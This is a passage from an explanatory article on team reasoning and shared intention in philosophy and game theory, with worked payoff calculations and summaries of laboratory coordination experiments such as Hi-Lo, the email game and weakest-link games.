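Another difficulty concerns the idea that Ann can intend something that is partly up to Bob. When she forms an intention, she settles a question. If she intends that they have dinner together, it seems that she has settled what Bob will do as well, but the dinner is shared only if he has a say. The philosopher David Velleman raised this problem, and the encyclopedia describes several responses:

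- Velleman suggests that each person forms a conditional intention: "I will if you will." Critics reply that two such intentions may settle nothing, because they are just as consistent with neither person acting.
- Bratman says that Ann can intend a joint action if she can reasonably predict that Bob will do his part. In the same way, she can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she can predict good weather.
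- Tuomela and Miller have Ann intend only her own part. But if her part is simply to walk at a certain pace, she could do it while tripping Bob up. If it is her part in a *shared* walk, they have assumed what they were trying to explain.

Team reasoning seems to avoid the problem, because Ann works out what is best for the pair but intends only her own part, which is up to her. Roth argues that this is not enough. Ann can choose "high" whatever Bob does, but she can't dance her part of a tango or lift her end of a heavy sofa if he doesn't join in. She may rank the tango above everything else they could do and still not be in a position to intend it.

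She therefore needs some reason to think that Bob will take part. Roth, like Browne, thinks that evidence about Bob would make team reasoning unnecessary, but without evidence Ann seems to have no right to rely on him. Roth concludes that anyone who considers team reasoning a distinct and rational way of thinking must accept that Ann is entitled to presume that Bob reasons this way too. She can presume this without evidence, but she should stop if she has evidence against it.

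In Hi-Lo, the presumption is quite plausible. Bob has nothing to gain by choosing differently, and Ann would be surprised if he did. The presumption is much harder to accept in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where Bob has an obvious motive to defect while Ann cooperates. She might be naive to rely on him there without evidence.

### Reasoning in the "we-mode"

Tuomela later moved away from the idea that ordinary intentions and beliefs are enough. He distinguished thinking in the "I-mode", as a private person, from thinking in the "we-mode", as a member of a group. A person in the we-mode takes part to satisfy an intention she presumes the group has collectively accepted.

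Someone can care about a group without being in the we-mode. Tuomela calls this the pro-group I-mode. *Mind the Economy/Justice 164*, a column in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, explains that a person may be generous, loyal and willing to make sacrifices while treating the group's good as a personal goal.

Hakli, Miller and Tuomela connect this distinction with Bacharach's theory in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (2010). They argue that Tuomela's concepts, combined with Bacharach's mathematics, support the view that we-mode reasoning cannot be reduced to I-mode reasoning. Hi-Lo gives one reason for this view. In the pro-group I-mode, Ann asks, "What should I do for us?" and, like any other altruist, cannot work out which option to choose. In the we-mode, she asks, "What should we do?" and can choose high.

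Petersson agrees that this change of viewpoint is what matters, but argues that Tuomela's definitions do not capture it. The definitions allow Ann to think of herself as a group member, intend to take part in what the group accepts, and believe that Bob will do the same, while still expecting the group to settle on low. Petersson thinks that Bratman's participants have the same difficulty, because each still thinks "I intend that we do this". He doesn't regard this as a serious fault in Bratman's theory, since Bratman never claimed that shared intentions would solve Hi-Lo.

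Petersson suggests that "we" belongs to the point of view from which a person intends something, and need not be part of what she intends. If Ann says "It's raining" just after phoning home, she may mean that it is raining at home, although she doesn't mention a place. Similarly, an intention in Ann's mind can have the pair as its agent without her thinking about the pair. This would explain how one person can reason as "we" even if the group has no mind of its own.

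Bardsley also doubts Tuomela's claim that people can rationally choose to switch to the we-mode. Élisabeth Pacherie makes much the same point using the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann, one of the players, asks "Which question should I ask?", she will arrive at the "I" question, and if she asks "Which question should we ask?", she will arrive at the "we" question. Either way, she has already taken one point of view before she chooses. People may be able to encourage this switch indirectly, for example by creating conditions in which they identify with one another.

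Other critics doubt that the we-mode is distinct from the I-mode. *Beyond team-directed reasoning* argues formally that team-directed reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain I-mode intention, so an important part of it reduces to individual reasoning with particular preferences. It also describes situations where team-directed reasoning does not guarantee successful cooperation. In *Joint actions* (2023), Seumas Miller (not the Miller who worked with Tuomela) questions whether the we-mode can be told apart from the pro-group I-mode. These criticisms are a reason for caution about the we-mode as a general theory of group life, but they do not show how someone who treats Bob's choice as something to predict would solve Hi-Lo.

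### Pacherie's less demanding version

Young children seem to act together intentionally, for example when they play or build something. Pacherie doubts that they can do this by forming intentions about each other's intentions, as Bratman's account appears to require. She therefore proposes what she calls "shared intention lite". Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science gives her conditions for two people to share an intention to do something:

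1. Each thinks of herself as a member of the team.
2. Each believes that they both do so.
3. Each reasons that this action is the best choice for the team.
4. Each therefore intends to do her part.

This leaves out the detailed plans that must fit together, the disposition to help and the many layers of common knowledge. It simplifies Gold and Sugden's idea, but Pacherie's aim is more modest. Gold and Sugden offer team reasoning as a replacement for other theories of shared intention, whereas she thinks people may share intentions in several ways, with more sophisticated ones developing from simple ones.

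Her conditions are easy to meet, but they do little to hold people to a plan. If Ann stops thinking of herself as part of the team, she loses her reason for doing her part, and nothing in the conditions gives Bob a claim on her. The conditions may be enough for lifting a table, but Ann and Bob would probably need something more for a season of restraint.

### Choosing an option and keeping to it

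The theories fit together better when treated as answers to different questions. Gold and Sugden suggest that Bratman describes people committed to making their plans fit but leaves open how they find plans that do. If two friends share an intention to go to Edinburgh and one of two trains is better for both, each can use team reasoning to work out which to take. Petersson observes that Bratman, Gilbert and Tuomela mainly describe how a group works once it has an intention, and say less about how people facing a social dilemma come to form one. People can therefore use team reasoning to choose an option, while shared intention or joint commitment keeps them to it over time.

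This division of labour matters most when people waver. In Smerilli's model, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma switch between "I" and "we", so Ann might choose restraint on Monday and think it foolish by Thursday. If she has formed an intention, she has a reason not to reconsider every time she sees the fish. If she is jointly committed with Bob, she owes him her restraint even when she is thinking only of herself.

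An obligation can change the game, though it doesn't remove the temptation. In the fishing game from the first section, Ann gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if she alone overfishes, 2 if both overfish and 1 if she alone holds back. Suppose that guilt or Bob's rebuke lowers her payoff by *c* if she breaks her word while he keeps his, but not if he breaks his too.

If Bob holds back, overfishing now brings her 4 − *c*. When *c* is more than 1, that is less than the 3 she gets by holding back too. If he overfishes, she still does better by overfishing. When *c* is more than 1 for both of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

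Let *p* be the probability that Bob holds back. Holding back is better for Ann if:

3*p* + (1 − *p*) > (4 − *c*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/*c*

If *c* is 2, she has to think it more than 50 per cent likely that Bob will hold back. If *c* is 4, more than 25 per cent is enough. Gilbert would say that Ann has a reason to keep the commitment whether or not she feels any guilt, so this is only a model of how commitment might affect someone's behaviour. Still, it suggests that commitment can reduce the assurance Ann needs, but not to zero.

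### Sharing an intention before having assurance

Whether people can share an intention before they have any assurance depends on what the assurance is about. Tuomela and Miller require Ann to believe that Bob will do his part, so on their account she needs assurance about his behaviour from the start. Searle allows her to have a we-intention without any assurance, but then she may be the only one who has it.

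For Bratman, a shared intention requires common knowledge of what each person intends. He says each person's intention needs the other's in order to last, but not in order to start, so neither has to wait for the other. Ann could form her intention first if she can reasonably predict that Bob will form his. They share an intention only once he has formed his and they both know it.

Gilbert seems to require the least. If Ann says, "Shall we hold back this season?" and Bob says, "Yes, let's," they can be jointly committed although neither has seen how the other behaves when the fish are plentiful. Ann also risks little by speaking first, because she has expressed only a readiness to commit together with Bob and is not bound if he says no.

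They still need to know that they have each expressed this readiness, but they can hear that for themselves. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough, because two people may both say they are ready without either taking the final step. And although Ann has heard that Bob is committed, she may not know that he will keep his commitment. Aumann's argument about promises in the stag hunt applies if Bob would lose nothing by breaking his word. If he takes the commitment seriously, his "yes" is some evidence of what he will do, so Ann has more assurance than she had before their exchange.

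## Laboratory tests of team reasoning

Team reasoning is hard to test, even when people choose as it predicts, because experimenters can see only what people choose. Gold cites work by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) in which 54 of 56 people chose high in each of two Hi-Lo games. When people play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, roughly 40 to 50 per cent cooperate, according to a 1995 review by David Sally.

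Neither figure shows that people reason as a team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann might cooperate because she cares about Bob, or because she expects him to cooperate and doesn't want to take advantage of him. Gold points out that identifying with a group tends to make people fonder of its members and more confident that they will cooperate. So if an experimenter made Ann and Bob feel like a group and they then cooperated more, we couldn't tell whether the cause was team reasoning, affection or confidence.

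Hi-Lo rules out altruism as an explanation for choosing high, but people may still choose it just because it stands out. So many people already choose high that an experimenter has little room to increase the proportion who do.

Failed predictions are ambiguous too. Karpus and Gold note that every test combines three hypotheses: that people can reason as a team, that this game leads them to do so, and that the experimenter has correctly identified the team's objective.

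### Staying one step ahead

The main rival explanation is level-k theory, in which each player thinks she is slightly more sophisticated than the other. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1 and does the same, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player replies to a mixture of all the levels below her own. Researchers usually assume that most people are at level 1 or 2, and often that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds.

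In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player assumes the other player is equally likely to choose high or low, and so chooses high. A level-2 player expects this and also chooses high. As shown earlier, assuming even odds leads to a contradiction if both players are fully rational and know it, but level-k theory doesn't assume that they are. Level-k theory and team reasoning both predict high in Hi-Lo, so testing between them requires games where their predictions differ.

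Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used 18 such coordination games with 126 students at the University of Trento. Each game showed three circles, and two anonymous players won money only if they chose the same one. In one game the payoffs in euros were:

| Both choose | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| First circle | 11 | 9 |
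| Second circle | 9 | 11 |
| Third circle | 10 | 10 |

If Ann is at level 1, she thinks each circle has a one in three chance of matching Bob's choice. She picks the first, because a third of 11 is more than a third of 10 or 9. Bob picks the second by the same argument, and they both get nothing. If Ann is at level 2, she expects Bob to pick the second circle, so she picks it too. At level 3, she expects Bob to have switched to the first, so she goes back to it. She doesn't pick the third circle at any level.

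A team reasoner looks for a pair of choices that the two players can actually achieve. The first two circles are mirror images, and the display labelled the players only "you" and "the other", so they had no shared way to single one out. If both pick blindly between these circles, they match half the time and get an average of 5 each. The third circle gives them 10 each for certain, provided that both see this. Level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose the third circle, but 88.9 per cent of the students chose it.

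Players might have used position on the screen to tell the mirror-image circles apart, so the experimenters rotated the circles. Students slightly favoured some positions, but even the strongest preference would have raised the chance of matching only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

Adding a dislike of inequality to level-k theory does not explain the results either. In another game, the two mirror-image circles each paid €10 to one player and €9 to the other, and the third paid €9 to each. The third was chosen by 69 per cent of players. To choose it for the sake of equality, a level-1 player would have to prefer €9 each to getting €10 while the other got €9. She would be giving up a euro to avoid being ahead, without making anyone better off.

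### When the same people stop choosing as a team

Team reasoning failed just as badly in other games. In all the games below, the third circle is best for a team that accounts for how hard it is to match, and level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose it.

| The other two circles pay | The third circle pays | Chose the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 88.9% |
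| 12, 9 and 9, 12 | 11, 10 | 69.0% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 5.6% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |

Team reasoning and level-k theory made conflicting predictions in nine of the 18 games. Team reasoning predicted the direction correctly in four of these games and level-k theory in five, measured against the one-third rate expected from random choice. The same students played every game, and Faillo and colleagues found little sign that they fell into distinct types. Most students chose as team reasoning predicts in some games and as level-k theory predicts in others, so the payoffs seem to matter more than the type of player.

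The third circle divides the money more equally than the other two in all four games where team reasoning did better, and in none of the other five. Making the third circle pay 8 to each player, instead of 8 to one and 7 to the other, raised its share of choices from 1.6 to 43.7 per cent.

The game with two pairs of 10s is the most puzzling failure. The players' interests don't conflict, and only the 9s offer a sure way to match, yet few people chose them. Faillo and colleagues suggest that some people see only that the 10s are better for everyone and don't notice how hard it is to match on one. They cite a study by van Elten and Penczynski, who inferred people's reasoning from messages recommending a choice. Very few of the messages mentioned the difficulty of settling on one of two identical options. People who miss this difficulty may well want what is best for the pair but not see how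 to get it.

Based on a pilot for the same experiment, Karpus and Gold suggest that a team may first pick out the outcomes with the greatest mutual benefit, and only then look for a way to choose between them. Such a team would discard the 9s and have to guess between the 10s. This accounts for three of the pilot's four failures. But it also implies that nobody in the larger experiment should choose 8 each over 10 and 9, since both players do better with either of the alternatives, and 43.7 per cent did choose it.

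Doubts about the other player could also matter. Suppose each player is on the team with probability ω, and anyone who is not picks one of the 10s at random. The plan "choose the 9s" pays 9 each if both are on the team, an average of 5 if neither is, and nothing if only one is. Picking a 10 at random pays an average of 5 whoever is on the team. The plan is therefore better when:

9ω² + 5(1 − ω)² > 5, so ω > 5/7, or about 0.71

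So a team reasoner with an ω of 60 per cent should choose a 10. But if those outside the team pick at random between the two unequal circles in the 11-9-10 game, the same calculation gives a threshold of two-thirds, which is almost as high. Doubt can explain the difference between 13.5 and 88.9 per cent only if people are far more confident in each other in one game than in the other. Bacharach's theory allows this, since he thought the payoffs affect whether people see a problem as "ours", but it does not predict such a large change.

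### Odd ones out

Bardsley and colleagues had used similar games in their 2010 experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In a typical game, players could match on any of four options worth 10 each or on a single option worth 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the option worth 9, as team reasoners should. In Nottingham, players chose each of the five options about equally often.

Karpus and Gold read the Nottingham result as favouring cognitive hierarchy theory, while Faillo and colleagues say that it contradicts both theories. The second reading seems right, because the result looks more like random choice. If people choose five options equally often, about one in five chooses the 9, which players at level 1 or above should never do.

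The other tasks in the session may explain the difference between the cities. People in Amsterdam also had to coordinate on words, and the best way to do this was often to find the odd one out. They may then have looked for the odd one out among the numbers. The word tasks in Nottingham gave people more scope to pick their favourites. If this explanation is right, people may use a way of coordinating only after they have learned it or been reminded of it. However, the experimenters thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

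The word tasks also give evidence on whether people just choose what catches their eye. When people had to choose the same car make as someone else from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often chose Ford. It is the only ordinary make on the list, so two people can coordinate on it even if both would rather have a Ferrari. In a 1994 study, people who had to name the same number as someone else tended to choose 1, but 1 was not the most common answer when people could name any number they liked. Coordinating therefore seems to involve more than noticing what stands out. But *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) points out that level-k theory can also explain the choice of Ford if players sort the cars into "the ordinary one" and "a luxury one".

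### When a mistake is expensive

Bardsley and Ule wanted a game in which the players' interests coincide completely, as in Hi-Lo, but in which the best reply to a partner who chooses at random is not also the best choice for the pair. They used one devised by the economist Herbert Gintis. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that amount. If they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers.

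The pair does best if both choose 10. But if Bob chooses at random, Ann loses an average of 8 by choosing 10, because she wins 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. Her best choices are then 2 and 3, which lose her an average of only 5.2. Gintis had suggested that team reasoning would fail completely in this game.

In Amsterdam, 44 people played the game, and 28 of them (64 per cent) chose 10. Only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. The same people also played a version in which a computer chose the partner's number at random, but the partner still won or lost real money. In that version, only 6 chose 10. The comparison is useful because concern for the partner was equally relevant in both versions. People evidently did not treat a human partner as if the partner were choosing at random.

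However, participants responded poorly when their partner was a computer choosing at random. Only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1, which is never better than 2 against such a partner. It is therefore hard to believe that calculations of this kind explain how people coordinate so well elsewhere.

The number 10 might have attracted people simply because it is a round number or the highest available. In a second experiment with 90 people, Bardsley and Ule changed which number paid most. In one version, prime numbers paid their full value and all others paid half, which made 7 the best number for the pair. The other versions required a short calculation, such as 8! divided by 7!. In each version, between 46 and 50 per cent of people made the team choice, and between 4 and 25 per cent chose the low numbers predicted by level-k theory.

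The same people then played with a computer programmed to make the team choice. Thirty-five changed their number, and 26 of them had chosen a lower one with a human partner. A few people may have worked out the best number but worried that their partner wouldn't. However, 83 per cent of those who chose the best number with the computer had also chosen it with a person, so most did not seem to have this worry.

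This is good evidence against the usual version of level-k theory, in which level-0 players choose at random, but not against a version in which they pick the biggest prize, since the number that was best for the team also paid the most. That second version predicts poorly in the 11-9-10 game, where it implies that Ann and Bob would choose different circles. The two experiments together therefore rule out more than either does alone.

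### Cooperation when each player could do better alone

In coordination games, nobody gains by deserting a partner who does her part. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, tested team reasoning where this protection is missing. They had 81 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, play five games with three options each. One of the games was:

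| Payoffs in pounds | Bob chooses C | Bob chooses D | Bob chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses C** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann chooses D** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| **Ann chooses E** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The players get the highest total if both choose C, but each could then gain a pound by switching to D. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose E. The other games also had C as the team choice and E as the equilibrium. A majority chose C in every game, with the share ranging from 53 to 86 per cent.

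Sugden replied in a 2008 comment that these results don't require everyone to be a team reasoner. According to Karpus and Gold, he suggested a population with 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent who choose at random. Level-1 players choose the option with the highest average payoff, so one can work out what this mix predicts in each game and compare it with the data. The next table gives the percentages choosing C, D and E, with level-1 players split evenly where two options tie.

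| Game | Level-1 choice | Sugden's mixture predicts | People chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shown above) | D | 53, 43, 3 | 53, 32, 15 |
| 2 | E | 53, 3, 43 | 57, 4, 40 |
| 3 | C or D | 73, 23, 3 | 56, 40, 5 |
| 4 | C | 93, 3, 3 | 86, 6, 7 |
| 5 | E | 53, 3, 43 | 54, 0, 46 |

The fit is fairly close except in the third game. Level-1 reasoning may also explain why the fourth game had so many team choices. In that game, C is also the best reply to random choice, so level-1 players would choose it without thinking about the pair. Colman and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to the large gain from cooperating, but the first game offers the same gain and only 53 per cent of choices there were team choices.

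Sugden's criticism therefore makes team reasoning a less dominant explanation but does not eliminate it. In games 1, 2 and 5, level-k players above level 0 never choose C, yet more than half of the participants did. Altruism is harder to rule out than level-k reasoning. If Ann expects Bob to choose C in the game shown, switching to D would gain her £1 and cost him £3, so she might choose C just because she cares about him.

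She would need to expect him to choose C, and 76 to 88 per cent of people who chose C, depending on the game, did expect this of the other player. The result fits Sugden's view that team reasoners need assurance. But the experimenters didn't ask people why they expected it, so some may have settled on C and then assumed that others would do the same.

### Changing the story

The same 81 people also made choices in response to four short stories, each with a list of ways to assign money to themselves and an unidentified partner. Two stories were about raising funds for a cause, and the other two were about a prize draw and a game of poker. In every list, one option gave the highest joint total and another gave the chooser the highest payoff.

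| Story | Cost of the joint option to oneself | Extra for the partner | Chose the joint option | Chose the selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Opposing a crop test site | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

The money always went to the players themselves, and the experimenters told them the stories were only there to help them understand the payoffs. People cooperated more than twice as often in the fund-raising stories as in the prize draw, even though the payoffs alone would lead one to expect the most cooperation in the prize draw, where each pound a player gave up brought the partner four. This supports Bacharach's idea that how people see a situation affects whether they think of it as a joint problem.

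It is weaker evidence that they then reasoned as a team. As in the fishing game, whatever Ann's partner chooses, he gains more from her choosing the joint option than she loses, so an altruist can choose it without predicting what he will do. The stories may have changed people's generosity rather than their reasoning.

A later study by Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in eight three-option games and four four-option games. Karpus and Gold describe the results as mixed, since choices in a game were often spread over at least two or three options. The study assumed that teams maximize the average payoff. In one game this meant payoffs of 2 for one player and 5 for the other, while a team seeking mutual advantage would have preferred 3 each. So people who didn't choose the option the study predicted for teams may have been reasoning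 as a team with a different objective. The games were also complicated, and many choices could have come from people picking at random or responding to someone they expected to pick at random.

### Labels and conflicts of interest

Another way to make coordination harder is to draw attention to the worse option. In Hi-Lo, an experimenter could name the options after flowers, call the low one "rose" and tell players that most people had chosen "rose" before. If many players then chose low, the experimenter could test whether making them feel like a group led more of them to choose high. Gold reports that Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra ran a small pilot with a design like this and found modest support for team reasoning.

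Labels can help people coordinate, but small conflicts of interest make them less effective. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that students in Chicago were good at matching on "Sears Tower" rather than "AT&T Building" when both choices paid both players the same. When each choice paid a different player slightly more, they did no better than chance. This is a serious problem for team reasoning, because the tower was just as famous as before and a pair that wanted the highest total payoff should still have chosen it. Andrea Isoni and colleagues, who presented similar games as bargaining over objects, found that people did better than chance despite a conflict, though worse than without one.

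Players can resolve a conflict over who gets more by choosing an equal option, even a wasteful one. Faillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Zoë Bett and colleagues in which two options paid 6 to one player and 7 to the other, and a third paid both the same. Everyone chose the third when it paid 6.5 or 6 each, and 78 per cent chose it even at 5 each, when either alternative would have paid both players more. When the alternatives both paid 10 to each player, very few people chose a third option that paid 9 each. A visible conflict may help people notice that they need a compromise, while they can overlook the need to choose between two equally attractive options.

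These results support the claim that people look for an option that both can recognize as theirs. They give less support to the claim that people work out which profile has the highest expected U, because players often ignored the best option when it was not also the fairest. In their fishery, Ann and Bob would probably find it easier to settle on an equal limit for both boats than on an efficient scheme that gives one of them more, even if a team reasoner would prefer the efficient scheme.

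None of the experiments that Karpus and Gold reviewed in 2016 tested how people come to reason as a team. Bacharach thought it happens through a change of frame, while Sugden thinks people choose to do it because they have some assurance. Karpus and Gold propose encouraging some players to think as a group and others as individuals before a simple coordination game, and asking the players to explain their choices. Such a test would vary the supposed cause of team reasoning, instead of inferring team reasoning from the payoffs people respond to.

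## From pairs to large groups without an organization

Ann and Bob could settle their fishing in a short talk. If a thousand boats work the same waters and there is no harbour authority, most of the skippers will never meet. To reason as a team, they need the same things a pair needs: common knowledge, identification with the group, agreement on the best profile and, in Sugden's version, assurance that the others will do their parts. Each of these gets harder to achieve as the group grows, but for different reasons.

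### Common knowledge among people who never meet

The number of facts in each level of common knowledge grows quickly with the size of the group. For Ann and Bob, the second level (knowing that the other knows) has two facts. For a thousand skippers, it has 999,000, and the third level has nearly a billion. Nobody could establish all these facts through private conversations.

A public event can create all the levels at once. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that this is part of what ceremonies, rallies and mass advertising are for. People at a ceremony see what happens and also see one another watching. Chwe observes that companies pay more per viewer to advertise on very popular television programmes when people want their product only if others have it too. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. Viewers learned about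 the computer and also knew that millions of others had just learned about it.

But a public event makes only its own content common knowledge. If a famous scientist warns on television that the fish are disappearing, everyone may know that everyone heard the warning, while nobody knows who believed it. A show of hands in a packed hall also reveals how people responded.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein used his "electronic mail game" in 1989 to show how much harder it can be to coordinate through private messages. In a simplified version, Ann and Bob each decide whether to stop fishing. If the stock is in danger and both stop, each gains 10. Anyone who stops alone, or when there is no danger, loses 12. Anyone who keeps fishing gets 0. The stock is in danger one time in four, and only Ann can see when it is. When it is, her computer emails Bob's, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms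 the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages reached them, and choose.

1. If Bob has received nothing, there is almost certainly no danger, so he carries on.
2. Suppose Ann's computer has sent a message and received no reply. Either her message got lost (a 1 per cent chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 per cent). It is slightly more likely than not that Bob has heard nothing and will carry on. By stopping, she would lose 12 more often than she gained 10, so she carries on too.
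3. Suppose Bob has received one message, but no confirmation of his reply. By the same calculation, Ann probably never got the reply, in which case she will carry on. So he carries on.
4. The argument repeats for any number of messages.

Ann and Bob therefore never stop, even after a hundred confirmations. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way. But the argument shows that many levels of "each knows that the other knows" can have very different consequences from common knowledge.

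Team reasoners can escape this trap with the plan "Ann stops if she sees danger, and Bob stops if he hears from her". When there is danger, the plan works 99 per cent of the time and gives each of them 10. In the other 1 per cent of cases, Ann loses 12 and Bob loses nothing, an average loss of 6. The expected value of U is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 6 = 9.84, compared with 0 if they never stop. Even if Ann gets no reply, following the plan is still better for the pair, because Bob may have received her message and be about to stop alone.

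So people who already have common knowledge that they are a team may not need common knowledge of every fact they act on. But Ann and Bob couldn't use the same unreliable emails to establish that they are a team, and a large group would probably need a public event to do so.

### Who "we" are and what is best for us

Simple team reasoning requires every member to identify with the group. If each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that both members of a pair do is 98 per cent. For a hundred people, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent, and for a thousand it is about 1 in 23,000. In practice, a large group would have to use a version that allows for people who do not identify with the group, such as restricted or circumspect team reasoning.

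Some philosophers have nevertheless wanted the group to include everyone. Gold and Sugden mention Martin Hollis as well as Regan and Anderson. Hollis sketched how "citizens of the world" might reason as a team, and suggested that Rousseau's social contract could be read as a change from individual to group agency through a collective act of commitment. Humanity has never made such a commitment, and Bacharach's psychological triggers give mixed grounds for hope, since people across the world can share a common fate but can't all meet face to face.

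A large group can sometimes agree on the best profile as easily as a pair can. If the fishery recovers only when every boat holds back, the skippers can all see what to do, whether there are two of them or a thousand. But if it recovers when any 80 of 100 boats hold back, there are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose the 80, and team reasoning gives the skippers no way to pick one. A rule that treats everyone alike, such as the same catch limit for every boat, avoids this choice. It may also be the only kind of plan that strangers could all work out separately.

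### When one person can spoil the result

The most striking effect of group size in the experiments is on assurance. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a stag hunt with more players and more options, now known as the weakest-link game. As Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16, and each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times her own effort.

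If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets 70 cents. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only 10 cents. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever that effort is, and all the players prefer the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7.

Suppose Ann thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. She should choose 7 rather than 1 if there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. This means she needs to be 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 95 per cent sure of each of 14 others if they choose independently. The table compares these thresholds with results from several studies collected in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. The thresholds are only a guide, because they are for the original payoffs and the studies used variants of the game.

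| Group size | Confidence needed in each other player | Groups whose lowest effort was 7 in round five | Groups whose lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | about 95% | 0% | 100% |

The players seem to have understood the game. In one stage van Huyck and colleagues removed the personal cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. At first 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the same players were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. Having chosen 7 together before helped them little, perhaps because everyone knew it had cost them nothing.

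Small size was not enough either, because the success in pairs came from people who kept the same partner. Crawford reports that when partners changed every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner can choose 7 a few times to encourage the partner to follow, but this makes less sense with someone the player is unlikely to meet again.

Large groups did better when one person could not spoil the result. In a related experiment, groups of nine were paid according to the group's median effort, which a single low choice barely affects. Effort didn't fall to the lowest level, but almost always settled at the first round's median. The outcome of a joint plan therefore depends heavily on whether it can work despite a few defections and on how people begin.

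These results are evidence against simple team reasoning as a description of what people in large groups do, because choosing 7 is just as clearly best for 16 people as for two. They are weaker evidence about circumspect team reasoning. If anyone outside the team chooses 1, a team reasoner needs as much confidence in the others as an individual reasoner does, as in the earlier example where all five companies had to hold back. A player who chose 1 might have been thinking only of herself, or wanted what was best for the group but doubted that all the others did.

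### Growing a group and talking to it

Weber asked how large firms and communities coordinate if large groups always fail to do so in the laboratory. He thought they might succeed by starting small. In each of five control sessions, 12 students played a weakest-link game together from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1. In 12 other sessions, two people played first and the rest joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew.

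In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round, and everyone knew this. Three of these groups still had a lowest effort of 7 when they reached 12 members. One more group held at 5 and another at 3 for several rounds. A sixth was at 4 when it reached full size and then fell back, and the other three had already fallen to 1. In the remaining three sessions, newcomers knew nothing about the group's past, and the lowest effort was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

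With so few sessions, the statistical evidence is fairly weak. If each session counts as one observation, the advantage of growing with a known history over the other two conditions falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Still, Weber describes these as the first laboratory groups of this size to coordinate regularly at high effort without talking.

A shared history can also make coordination harder. In one session, group members came to expect the lowest effort to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their own effort in anticipation. In another experiment by Weber, a participant acting as manager decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers added people too fast at first, and the lowest effort dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that coordinated on effort levels of 6 and 7.

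Later studies suggest that growth need not follow a schedule set from outside. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave groups and let groups merge. Large groups coordinated efficiently in most of the communities studied. These groups seem to have formed around small "seed" groups whose members chose the highest effort and trusted one another not to panic at an occasional dip, and players who had doubts at first eventually joined.

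All these games reward people for matching. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, found that people voluntarily contributed more to a public good when their group grew slowly than when it grew fast. Slow growth left both newcomers and existing members better off.

Communication is a less reliable remedy. Weber cites evidence that it helps small groups in coordination games, but that large groups struggle to coordinate even with it. When one member sends a message to 15 others, no one can tell from it whether all 15 believe it, and in a weakest-link game one sceptic can ruin the result.

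Groups that grow while newcomers can see the earlier rounds provide good evidence about assurance, but they do not show that anyone reasoned as a team. A newcomer who has seen ten rounds of 7 can predict another 7 and choose 7 because it is her own best reply.

### Losing everything unless the group reaches a target

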